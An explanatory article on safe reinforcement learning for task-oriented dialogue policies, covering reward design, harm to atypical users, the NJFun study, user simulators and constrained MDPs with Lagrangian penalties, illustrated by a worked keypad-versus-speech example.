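# Safe reinforcement learning for dialogue policies facing an unknown user

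## What is a dialogue policy, and how does reinforcement learning train one?

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people, in speech or in text, often to complete a task such as booking a table or finding a train. At every point in the conversation, the program must choose its next action, such as asking for a missing detail, checking that it heard correctly, making an offer or ending the call. The *dialogue policy* is the rule that determines this choice, and the *dialogue manager* is the component that holds the rule. Engineers traditionally wrote these rules by hand. In reinforcement learning, the program tries different actions, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts over many dialogues towards the actions that score well.

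An *unknown user*, someone the system has never interacted with, is difficult to serve. The system may have records of thousands of dialogues with other people but no data on how this user speaks, how patient they are, or how much a mistake would harm them. Safe reinforcement learning for dialogue aims to train policies that serve such users acceptably, not just policies that score well on average.

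### A restaurant booking, turn by turn

Researchers developed most of these methods on *slot filling*, in which the system must obtain a fixed set of values from the user. For a restaurant, the slots might be area, price and type of food. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (Ni, Young and colleagues, 2021) divides a traditional system of this kind into four modules: language understanding, state tracking, the policy, and language generation. A telephone system also needs a speech recogniser before these modules and a speech synthesiser after them.

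Suppose a caller opens by asking for cheap Thai food. The recogniser turns the sound into candidate sentences, each with a confidence score; say it scores "cheap" high and "Thai" low. The understanding module extracts the meaning (price = cheap, food = Thai), and the state tracker adds both values, with their scores, to a running summary of the conversation. The policy takes that summary as input and picks a *dialogue act*, which is a compact instruction. Carrara (2019), in *Reinforcement learning for dialogue systems optimization with user adaptation*, gives the example of a request for the area, which the generation module words as "Where do you want to eat?" The whole booking might then run like this:

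| Turn | State before the system acts | Action | What the caller does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cheap (score 0.9), Thai (0.5), area unknown | ask for the area | names the centre | −1 |
| 2 | cheap (0.9), Thai (0.5), centre (0.8) | ask whether Thai is right | confirms | −1 |
| 3 | all three values known, Thai confirmed | offer a restaurant | accepts | −1 |
| 4 | offer accepted | book the table | has what they wanted | −1 + 30 |

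The *state* is the tracker's summary, the *action* is the dialogue act, and the *reward* is the number in the last column. The *transition* is the step from one row to the next, and it depends on the caller. If they mumble, change their mind or hang up at turn 2, the third row will be quite different.

### Return and reward

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount on later rewards. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes this as a common way to formulate dialogue policy learning. "Markov" means that the state includes everything from the past that affects what happens next, so it must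 record which questions the system has already asked. Because recognisers make mistakes, some systems use a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the states the dialogue might be in, as in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017).

As Carrara points out, $P$ and $R$ amount to a model of the user. Nobody knows them in advance, and they vary a lot from one person to the next. A policy that is optimal for the callers in a data set as a whole may be bad for the current caller.

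The *return* of a dialogue is the discounted sum of its rewards,

$$G = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_i ,$$

and the usual aim is a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return. What that rewards in practice depends on the numbers. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Affordable On-line Dialogue Policy Learning*, used a typical scheme for restaurant search: −1 for each turn, +30 if the dialogue succeeds, no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and a limit of twenty turns. The four-turn booking above returns 30 − 4 = 26. A success that takes eighteen turns returns 12, and a dialogue that runs to the limit without success returns −20. If the caller slams the phone down after four turns, the return is −4, so on this scale a quick hang-up beats a long, patient failure.

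Other experiments use slightly different rewards. *Cross-domain Dialogue Policy Transfer via Simultaneous Speech-act and Slot Alignment* (2018) uses the PyDial toolkit's reward of −1 per turn and +20 for success. *Agent-Aware Dropout DQN for Safe and Efficient On-line Dialogue Policy Learning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) uses −0.05 and +1, which is the PyDial scheme divided by twenty and so favours the same policies. Discounting can also replace the turn penalty, and Carrara interprets a $\gamma$ below 1 as the risk that the user leaves at any given turn. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and no penalty, the +30 is worth 25.7 at turn 4 and 12.5 at turn 18, almost the same as with the penalty.

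A fixed penalty per turn is crude because it treats every turn alike. *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue* (2021) instead uses a reward for each turn, learned from data. In its example, a conversation between a tourist and an information centre, the turn where the transaction happens gets the highest reward, and the closing pleasantries get roughly a tenth as much.

### How the policy learns

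To choose well at turn 2, the system needs to know what each action is worth once everything that follows is counted in. The *Q-function* supplies this number. It is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,\right].$$

The Q-function of an optimal policy satisfies the Bellman equation,

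$$Q^{*}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a'),$$

and picking the action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state is optimal. Take turn 2 of the booking, with "Thai" still doubtful. Suppose that offering a restaurant at once needs two more turns and ends in the right booking 60% of the time, while checking first needs three turns and succeeds 95% of the time. Then the offer is worth −2 + 0.6 × 30 = 16 and the check is worth −3 + 0.95 × 30 = 25.5, so the policy should check. More generally, under this reward an extra question pays for itself if it raises the chance of success by more than one in thirty. Those percentages are averages over whichever users supplied the data, and a caller who loathes being asked twice has different ones.

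The system can only estimate such values for actions that it has tried, and trying an action whose value is uncertain is called *exploration*. The standard recipe is *ε-greedy*:

$$a = \begin{cases} \text{a random action} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon, \\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s,a') & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon. \end{cases}$$

Designers let $\varepsilon$ shrink as data accumulate, for example as $\varepsilon(i) = e^{-\lambda i}$ after $i$ recorded transitions, where $\lambda$ sets the speed of the decay. The earliest users therefore face the most random acts. Even with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, a ten-turn dialogue has a 65% chance of containing at least one random act. Carrara warns against exposing new users to this randomness because the risk that they give up is too high.

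*Fitted-Q* learning uses a batch of recorded dialogues instead of new experiments. Each record is a transition $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)$ of state, action, reward and next state. The algorithm starts with a guess $\hat{Q}$, often zero everywhere, and computes a target $y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s'_i, a')$ for each record. It then fits a regression (decision trees, a neural network or a linear model) that predicts $y_i$ from $s_i$ and $a_i$, takes the fitted function as the new $\hat{Q}$, and repeats until the function stops changing or a set number of rounds has passed. In the first round, only the targets for the final turns of successful dialogues include the +30 reward, and each later round carries it back one more turn. Confidence scores are continuous, so there are infinitely many states and a regression is needed in place of a table. Users face no random actions while the algorithm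 runs, but the dialogues must first be recorded, and the estimate for an action that nobody tried in a given state is guesswork.

### NJFun: a policy from 311 telephone calls

NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, was one of the early systems to learn from real people. It asked for an activity, a town and a time of day, then searched a database. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes how the developers made exploration bearable for callers. They fixed every obvious decision by hand, so that the system could not, for example, say goodbye in its opening line, and they let it ask for any one item at most twice. The system learned whether to use an open prompt ("How may I help you?") or a specific request, and whether to confirm the speech recogniser's output, two questions on which experts disagreed.

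They also reduced the state to seven features, such as which item the system was working on and the recogniser's confidence. That left 62 states, 42 of which offered a choice between two actions, so there were still $2^{42}$ possible policies, about 4.4 trillion. During training the system chose between the two actions at random, and the designers worded the prompts so that any sequence of choices would make sense to a caller.

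Fifty-four AT&T employees were given six set tasks each and produced 311 complete training dialogues. The system received a reward only at the end of each dialogue, +1 if the database query exactly matched all three items in the task and −1 otherwise. Singh and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities $P$ by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state, then solved the resulting MDP. The learned policy opened with the broad question, used more specific prompts when it had to ask again, and confirmed mainly when confidence was low.

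They then tested it on 21 new people in 124 dialogues. Task completion rose from 52% to 64%, but the increase was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). A measure that gave credit for partly correct queries improved significantly. None of the five survey measures of callers' opinions changed significantly, including whether they would use the system regularly.

The average combines a gain on later tasks with a drop on the first ones. On each person's last four tasks, completion rose from 46% under the random training policy to 69% under the learned one. On the first two tasks, when callers were still new to the system, it fell from 66% to 55%. That fall is not statistically significant, and because everyone did the tasks in the same order, it is hard to separate the effect of inexperience from that of the tasks themselves. Still, Singh and colleagues suspected that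 their policy suited practised users slightly better, and suggested retraining it for a service whose callers are mostly novices.

The model also overestimated how well the learned policy would perform. It predicted an average reward of 0.53, equivalent to completing 77% of tasks, but the test callers completed 64%. One likely reason is that the policy was chosen from 4.4 trillion candidates because it looked best on 311 dialogues, and a policy chosen this way tends to look better on those dialogues than it would on new ones.

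### When the policy is a language model

NJFun's designers could check every action beforehand because there were so few. A language model writes its reply directly, so the natural action is the whole reply, the state is the conversation so far, and the transition is whatever the user writes back. An action can also be a single token (a word or fragment of a word), as in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024), which gives a reward at the end for how well the agent reached its goal. Either way, nobody can vet every possible reply in advance. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ twenty-token replies, most of them gibberish.

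The reward changes as well. Log files can record whether a query matched a task, but not whether a piece of advice was any good, so the score often comes from users' ratings or from a second model trained to predict them. Spoken dialogue research did this first. In *Learning from Real Users* (2015), a neural network predicted whether each dialogue with a paid volunteer had succeeded, and the policy learned from that prediction. The comparison system learned only from dialogues where the volunteer's verdict agreed with an objective check, and needed about 850 dialogues to collect 500 usable ones. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) reports reward models that requested a user rating in only 454 of 2,550 training dialogues and used their own predictions in the rest. This spares users considerable effort, but any consistent error in the predictor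 becomes part of what the policy maximises.

### What "unsafe" and "safe" mean

Work on dialogue policies uses "unsafe" for three different kinds of harm:

- The user gives up, like the simulated caller in Chang and colleagues' example who quits after repeated requests to say it again.
- The system takes a wrong or irreversible action, such as paying for the wrong ticket.
- The reply itself is harmful or manipulative, whether or not the task gets done.

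"Safe" is just as ambiguous, and a policy can earn the word in one sense while failing in another: a system that rarely loses a caller once trained may have driven away hundreds during training. The word can promise any of the following:

- Limited cost: the average rate of some bad event stays below a set level, as in Carrara's limit on how often users hang up.
- Limited tail risk: outcomes stay tolerable even in the worst few per cent of cases.
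- Safe learning: performance stays acceptable while the policy is still learning, which is how Chen and colleagues use the word.
- No loss against a baseline: the new policy does at least as well as the one it replaces.

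## Why can maximising task reward harm a user the system has not met?

Reward-only optimisation means choosing the policy with the highest expected return, with no separate limit on harm. It can treat a newcomer badly for five separate reasons:

- The expected return is an average over users, so a gain for most people can outweigh a serious loss for a few.
- A penalty on every turn rewards haste.
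- All outcomes go into one sum, where successes can make up for failures.
- The system learns by trying things out on real people.
- The new user may behave differently from everyone in the training data.

### An average can hide a minority

When a telephone system has probably misheard an answer, it can ask the caller to repeat it, which risks another recognition error, or to type it on the keypad, which avoids that error but annoys some people. *Safe transfer learning for dialogue applications* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2018) simulates this choice with callers who never hang up when asked to speak but who each have their own probability of hanging up when asked to type.

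A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. Speech succeeds 85% of the time, and nobody hangs up. The keypad always succeeds unless the caller hangs up. 95% of callers are patient and hang up at the keypad 2% of the time. The other 5% are impatient and hang up at the keypad 50% of the time. The system cannot tell which callers are patient.

| Callers | Share | Success by speech | Success by keypad |
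|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 95% | 85% | 98% |
| Impatient | 5% | 85% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100% | 85% | 95.6% |

The keypad works for 98% of patient callers, who make up 95% of the total, and for 50% of impatient callers, so its overall success rate is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.956. Speech works for 85% of both groups. With the restaurant reward of +30 for success and −1 per turn, a one-turn request earns 27.7 on average by keypad and 24.5 by speech. A policy that maximises only this reward therefore sends everyone to the keypad. Out of 2,000 callers, that gives 247 more successes among the 1,900 patient ones than speech would, and 35 fewer among the 100 impatient ones.

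Collecting more data of the same kind would not change the choice. The system would still choose the keypad if a quarter of callers were impatient, because the two options break even only when 27% are. The system lacks a way to tell callers apart. If it had one, the same reward would lead it to use the keypad for patient callers and speech for impatient ones, and 97.4% of all calls would succeed.

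Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this pattern *representation disparity*: a low average loss alongside a high loss for some small group. Their opening example is speech recognisers, which are accurate overall but make systematically more errors on minority accents. If group $k$ makes up a share $\alpha_k$ of users and has average loss $R_k$, the overall loss is

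$$R = \sum_k \alpha_k R_k ,$$

so a group counts in training only in proportion to its size. At the keypad, the impatient callers' success rate drops by 35 percentage points, which takes 1.75 points off the average. The patient callers' rate rises by 13 points, which adds 12.35.

### When people who hang up stop calling

Now suppose that everyone who hangs up leaves for good and everyone else calls again. In the first round, 88 of the 2,000 callers hang up, a rate of 4.4%. That leaves 1,862 patient callers and 50 impatient ones. In the second round, about 62 of these 1,912 people hang up, so the rate falls to 3.3%, and in the third it falls to 2.6%. The system has not changed. The rate falls because the people it serves worst are leaving, but anyone watching only the rate would think the system was improving.

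A hang-up gives the system some information about a caller, since 50 of the 88 who hung up in the first round were impatient, but the information comes too late to use.

New callers do not fix the statistics either. Hashimoto and colleagues model the expected number of users in group $k$, written $\lambda_k$, as

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k ,$$

where $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction who stay, which falls as their loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers in each round. At the keypad, $\nu$ is 0.98 for patient callers and 0.50 for impatient ones. Each group settles at $b_k/(1-\nu)$, which is fifty rounds' worth of arrivals for the patient and two for the impatient. If 5% of newcomers are always impatient, they end up as only 0.2% of the people using the system. Its logs will contain hardly any trace of them, though it goes on losing half of each new batch on their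 first call.

Retraining on the remaining users can make this worse. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, a model must give the same number to two equal groups, one of which wants −1 and the other 1. The loss is the squared distance from what a user wants, and the fraction of users who stay is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. An answer of 0 treats both groups equally, but the balance is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, retraining moves the answer towards it, more of its members stay, and its lead grows. Near the balance point, a small lead grows by a factor of $3/e$, about 1.10, in every round. In a simulated classification task, the model began with similarly high accuracy on two groups of equal size, but after 500 rounds one group had almost vanished from the data.

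*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) uses a similar model of users staying and leaving to study fairness rules over time. An optimal decision under such a rule changes who is present at the next step, so it may no longer be optimal then.

Chang and colleagues describe a related loop in dialogue systems that learn while in use. A poor policy gives people a bad experience, so too few of them use the system to provide the data needed to improve it. The researchers take it as given that people can stop using the system, and look for solutions in safer behaviour and faster learning. The system's owners should notice this loop because it starts with a policy that is bad for nearly everyone. The keypad loop is harder to spot because the policy is good for most callers and the success rate rises as the others leave.

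How fast either loop runs in a real service depends on how people decide to leave, and these examples make assumptions about that. If half the impatient callers who hung up tried again the next day, the measured rate would fall more slowly. Chang and colleagues tested their methods on a user simulator over a set number of dialogues, so their experiments measure how badly a policy performs while it learns, but not how many customers it would lose.

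### Haste, and failures that successes pay for

When each turn is penalised, a policy can raise its score by skipping courtesies. In Carrara's example, a system that does not say "Hello" completes the task faster, but the dialogue is less pleasant, and more users may hang up or never come back. Carrara suggests greeting new users and getting straight to the point with regular ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a greeting adds one turn and prevents 2% of new callers from hanging up on a booking that would have succeeded. On the +30 and −1 scale, it gains 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 and loses 1, so the policy drops it. If each caller saved in this way went on to make ten more bookings, worth 26 each like the four-turn booking earlier, the greeting would bring in another 0.02 × 10 × 26 = 5.2. The policy still drops it because the return covers only one dialogue.

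The per-turn penalty is harshest on callers who need more time. Suppose the speech recogniser makes many errors on a caller's speech, so the caller needs sixteen more turns and has an even chance of success. With a reward of 30 for success and a penalty of 1 per turn, continuing is worth 0.5 × 30 − 16 = −1, and ending the call is worth 0. If the policy can end the call, it maximises reward by hanging up on this caller.

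It is less clear how often haste drives away real users. Carrara and colleagues hypothesise that it does, but in their simulation users hang up because of the keypad, with a probability the researchers set.

Putting everything into one sum causes a different problem, which would arise even if all callers were identical. Carrara illustrates it with a self-driving car whose reward is a weighted sum of speed and crashes. Many combinations of speed and crashes give the same total, and the manufacturer cannot control which of them the optimal policy will produce. The same is true of a dialogue reward of, say, +30 for a success and −20 for a hang-up. Ignoring turns, a policy with 90% successes, 10% ordinary failures and no hang-ups scores 27, and so does one with 94% successes and 6% hang-ups. A policy with 95% successes and 5% hang-ups scores 27.5, so maximising reward favours it over the policy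 with no hang-ups. A company that would never accept one hang-up in twenty can express that in this reward only by guessing at a bigger penalty.

### Learning at the caller's expense

All these calculations assume that the probabilities are already known, but the system first has to learn them, possibly from live dialogues with real people. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Dialog Policy Learning with Hindsight and User Modeling*, argue for learning from as few dialogues as possible because of the considerable cost of interacting with people and the very poor experience that low-quality conversations give them.

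Chang and colleagues put a number on the damage. They took a success rate of 65% as the lowest acceptable level and measured how far, and for how long, a learning policy stayed below it:

$$\text{RI} = \int_0^T \max\bigl(0,\ 0.65 - p(t)\bigr)\,dt ,$$

where $p(t)$ is the success rate after $t$ dialogues. This *Risk Index* is roughly the number of extra failures, compared with a system that succeeds exactly 65% of the time, during the periods when the policy falls short. For a policy that learned with no help from a teacher, it was 203, and the policy needed about 3,200 dialogues to reach a success rate of 70%. When only 30% of the simulated users reported whether the dialogue had succeeded, the index rose to 608. Chang and colleagues could not even estimate when that policy would reach 70%, after 10,000 dialogues of training.

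Exploring less does not fully solve the problem. Singh and colleagues noted that a learned policy is unreliable in states it has rarely visited, so they were pleased that random choices had given NJFun a fairly even spread of data. Unusual users are likely to lead a system into rarely visited states, so its estimates will be worst for them.

In the keypad example, the system would need to try the keypad on around 100 impatient callers to learn their hang-up rate to within about ten percentage points. Finding that many would take 2,000 calls, and about 50 of the 100 would hang up. Someone would also have to know which callers were impatient.

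### How different are users, really?

How much a policy trained on pooled data harms an individual user depends on how much users differ. Two earlier results in Carrara's review suggest that these differences matter. Schatzmann and colleagues (2005) found that policies trained on a crude user simulator did badly against more sophisticated ones. Lemon and Liu (2007) trained policies for cooperative and uncooperative users under high and low noise. Training with more noise generally helped, but no policy was best for all users.

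Carrara tested this directly with a game in which two players try to agree on one of four appointment times. Each player has private preferences among the times. A player can propose a time, accept one, ask for a repeat or end the dialogue. Simulated recognition errors corrupt some proposals. The score is higher if the agreed time suits both players, and it shrinks by a tenth with every turn. Carrara trained one policy on each of seven handcrafted users, then tested every policy on every user for 1,000 dialogues, and repeated the experiment ten times.

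The table below shows each user's score with the policy trained on that user and with two of the other policies. The means in the last row weight every user equally.

| Handcrafted user | Own policy | Policy trained on the user who always accepts | Policy trained on the user who leaves after one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picky, leaves if pressed | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| The same, with clearer confidence scores | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
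| The same again, slightly less picky | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Mostly refuses, proposes at random | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Always insists on their favourite time | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Always accepts | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.06 |
| Leaves after one turn | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The policy trained on the most agreeable user scores 1.30 with that user and 0.03 with the one who leaves after a turn. It does fairly well with the other users who never leave early, but loses at least a third of the achievable score with each of the four who might. Of the seven single-user policies, the one trained on the least tolerant user has the highest mean and the highest worst-case score. Easy-going users do somewhat worse under it, by 0.24 points for the one who always accepts. These users are exaggerated types, and a real population would not contain equal numbers of each.

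Carrara then repeated the test with models of four real people. Each person had played around 100 games against other people, and each model chose its moves by looking up the five most similar situations in that person's games. This time the gaps were small:

| Model of | Score with own policy | Lowest score with another's policy | Whose policy that was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 1.077 | 1.041 | Nico's |
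| Nico | 1.251 | 1.231 | Merwan's |
| Will | 1.126 | 1.109 | Nico's |
| Merwan | 0.998 | 0.903 | Nico's |

Each model still did best with its own policy, but using another model's policy reduced performance by at most 10% for Merwan's model and at most about 3% for the other three. The four people had played differently, with Merwan accepting a proposal in 7% of his moves and Nico in 35%. Carrara, Laroche and Pietquin (2017), in *Online learning and transfer for user adaptation in dialogue systems*, explain that the learned policies were nevertheless quite similar. Users who behave differently can therefore still need similar policies.

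Carrara compared policies adapted to each user with a generic policy trained on a mixture of users. Adaptation clearly raised scores for the handcrafted users. For the human models, it shortened dialogues but left scores and task completion about the same, which is evidence against assuming that every user needs a separate policy.

However, none of the four people ever ended a dialogue, so the models of them contain no information about what would make them leave. They were also playing a fully cooperative game with another person, which gave them little reason to quit. In the handcrafted test, a policy trained on an agreeable user did the most harm to users who could hang up, and data from these four players cannot show how common such users are.

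Language models now often play the user in training and testing, and they tend to be too cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people and varied less. They gave complete information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach quietly where people would object. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with real ones. On a 0 to 100 scale of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

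The people in this study were paid volunteers playing assigned customer roles, so someone with a real flight to change might differ even more from the simulators. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that direct comparisons of this kind are still rare.

### Would a better reward solve this?

A crude reward explains some of these problems, though perhaps not all. Designers could improve it by rewarding a greeting, penalising hang-ups and counting the future bookings lost when a customer leaves. The τ-bench reward checks only whether the database ends up in the expected state, and Zhou and colleagues found it largely unrelated to how people rated the conversation, including whether they would use the agent again.

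If the reward accurately measured all these effects on users, the policy would not harm them by rushing. It would greet new users if greetings were worth the time, and it would earn no extra reward by abandoning a slow caller whose booking mattered.

Penalising hang-ups would only partly stop successes from offsetting failures. In the keypad example, a penalty above about 72 points would make the system choose speech, but that threshold depends on the measured hang-up rate. After one round of dropout, the rate falls to 3.3% and the threshold rises to 108. If designers noticed the problem only then and added a penalty of 80, the system would still choose the keypad. Even a well-chosen penalty does not cap the number of hang-ups, because enough successes can always offset more of them, whereas a constraint sets the limit directly.

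A more accurate reward would still be averaged over users. A penalty large enough to protect the impatient 5% moves everyone to speech, which lowers the success rate of the patient 95% from 98% to 85%. To do better, the system has to find out who is impatient. Otherwise, its designers have to decide how much extra weight to give the worst-served users, and they can't determine that by scoring each dialogue more accurately.

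The system would still explore on real people. A heavier penalty for hang-ups teaches it to avoid the keypad sooner, but if it learns only from its own dialogues, it can't learn this until at least one user has hung up.

A reward scores only what has already happened, so it cannot predict how a new user will react. If simulated users supply the scores, the reward may also carry over errors from the training data. Zhou and colleagues had language models and people rate the same conversations, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

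## How does a safety constraint differ from a penalty in the reward?

Where a penalty adds harm and success into one sum, a constraint keeps two separate accounts: the policy earns as much reward as it can while the harm stays below a stated limit. The formal version is the *constrained Markov decision process* (constrained MDP, or CMDP). It adds two things to an ordinary MDP: a cost $C(s,a)$, which counts unwanted events, and a budget $\beta$, the largest expected cost that the policy may incur. If $G_c = \sum_i \gamma^i c_i$ is the total cost of one dialogue, the problem is

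$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c] \le \beta .$$

Carrara applies this to dialogue by treating a hang-up as the cost, which makes $\beta$ the highest hang-up rate the service can tolerate. If a hang-up has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and there is no discounting, the expected cost equals the probability of a hang-up. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, a hang-up at turn 10 counts for only 0.63, so a policy could look safer just by delaying hang-ups.

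The penalised version has no limit. It multiplies the cost by a penalty weight $\lambda$ and subtracts it from the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G - \lambda G_c\,].$$

Constraints and penalties are closely related, because a common way to solve the constrained problem is to solve the penalised one repeatedly with different values of $\lambda$.

### How a limit becomes a weight

The *Lagrangian* combines the return, the cost and the limit in one expression, with $\lambda \ge 0$:

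$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \lambda\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c] - \beta\bigr).$$

For any fixed policy, we can minimize this expression over $\lambda$. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the expression decreases without bound as $\lambda$ grows. If the policy keeps to the limit, the minimum is its expected return, reached at $\lambda = 0$. The policy with the highest minimum therefore solves the constrained problem.

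For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\beta$ is constant, so the best policy is the one with the highest penalised return. Finding it is an ordinary MDP problem with reward $r - \lambda c$, which fitted-Q or any other reinforcement learning algorithm can work on. Replacing a limit with a weighted penalty in this way is called *Lagrangian relaxation*.

It remains to find $\lambda$. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, describe a loop that trains a policy for the current $\lambda$, measures its expected cost $\hat{G}_c$, and then adjusts the weight:

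$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat{G}_c - \beta)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. When the policy breaks the limit, $\lambda$ rises and the next policy is more careful. When there is slack, $\lambda$ falls and the next policy can go after more reward. A fixed penalty is the special case $\eta = 0$, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, point out.

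### The keypad example, solved both ways

In the keypad example, speech succeeds on 85% of calls with no hang-ups, and the keypad on 95.6% with 4.4% hang-ups. Let $q$ be the share of calls on which the system asks for the keypad. Count each success as 1 and leave out the turn penalty, which is the same for both options. The success rate is $0.85 + 0.106q$, the hang-up rate is $0.044q$, and the penalised objective is

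$$0.85 + (0.106 - 0.044\lambda)\,q .$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so its highest point is at one end. The best policy always uses the keypad if $\lambda$ is below $0.106/0.044 \approx 2.41$ and always uses speech if $\lambda$ is above it. (On the +30 reward scale, this is the 72-point threshold from before.) Raising $\lambda$ from 2.40 to 2.42 cuts hang-ups from 4.4% to zero and success from 95.6% to 85%.

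With a limit of 2.2% on hang-ups, $0.044q$ can be at most 0.022. The best policy therefore uses the keypad on half of all calls and succeeds on 90.3% of them.

Suppose the update rule runs after each large batch of callers, with $\eta = 10$ and $\lambda$ starting at 0. The system first uses the keypad for everyone, which puts the hang-up rate 0.022 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.22 per batch. After eleven batches $\lambda$ reaches 2.42 and the system switches to speech. Nobody hangs up in the next batch, so $\lambda$ drops back to 2.20 and the system returns to the keypad. From then on the two policies alternate. Neither policy solves the constrained problem, but over many batches their average approaches 2.2% hang-ups and 90.3% success.

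### Why the best policy may have to toss a coin

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is *deterministic*, meaning that it takes the same action every time it is in the same state. A constrained MDP may not. Beutler and Ross proved in 1985 that the optimal policy under a constraint is a random mixture of two deterministic ones, a result that Carrara uses for dialogue. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, give the odds. If the budget lies between the expected costs $c_1$ and $c_2$ of two candidate actions, the policy takes the costlier one with probability

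$$p = \frac{\beta - c_1}{c_2 - c_1},$$

which for the keypad is $(0.022 - 0)/(0.044 - 0) = 0.5$.

On a graph with hang-ups on the horizontal axis and successes on the vertical axis, speech is at (0, 85) and the keypad is at (4.4, 95.6). Choosing between them at random, with suitable probabilities, reaches any point on the straight line between them. A penalty can't single out a point in the middle of that line, because one end or the other always scores at least as well. At exactly $\lambda = 2.41$ every mixture scores the same, so even that weight doesn't identify the half-and-half mixture as the answer.

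A penalty can also miss a good deterministic policy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system asks for speech twice before it tries the keypad, and that this rule succeeds on 89% of calls with 2% hang-ups. Choosing between speech and the keypad with a coin weighted to give the same 2% hang-ups would succeed on 89.8%. The rule therefore lies just below the line joining those two policies, and for every $\lambda$ one of them scores higher than the rule. But if the company won't choose at random, the rule is the best choice under a 2.2% limit, since the only alternative within that limit is speech at 85%. In general, as Ramirez and colleagues stress, a weighted sum reaches only the trade-offs on the outer, convex edge of what is possible.

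The reward lost by requiring a deterministic policy varies. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, constructs a case in which this requirement loses the whole difference between the best and the worst policy. It also proves that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every large case. The loss in a real dialogue system may be much smaller. The keypad example has only two deterministic policies, whereas NJFun had 4.4 trillion, so one of them may well be close to the limit.

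### A rate that people can discuss

The penalty weight sets how many lost successes are as bad as one hang-up. Few managers or callers could say whether 2.41 is the right number, but they can have an opinion on a hang-up rate of 2.2%, and anyone with the call logs can check that rate.

The exchange rate also produces different behaviour when the mix of callers changes. The table varies the share of impatient callers and leaves the rest of the keypad example unchanged.

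| Impatient callers | Hang-ups if everyone gets the keypad | λ at which the policy switches to speech | Hang-ups with λ fixed at 2 | Keypad use under a 2.2% limit | Success under that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 4.07 | 3.0% | 74% | 93.9% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 2.41 | 4.4% | 50% | 90.3% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 1.21 | 0% | 32% | 87.7% |

With $\lambda$ fixed at 2, hang-ups rise as impatient callers become more common, then suddenly drop to zero. No single weight would give a hang-up rate of about 2% in all three populations. A limit on the hang-up rate means the same thing in every row, so the designer can keep it unchanged when the population changes. The system still has to be retrained, because the right share of keypad calls differs from row to row and the system must measure the new hang-up rate to find it.

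To recalibrate the weight $\lambda$, Carrara simulates dialogues for a range of values up to 10,000, measures the average cost at each, and picks the smallest value that keeps the cost within the budget. The costs vary so much that a decent calibration curve takes many simulations, and he calls tuning $\lambda$ tedious compared with using an interpretable $\beta$.

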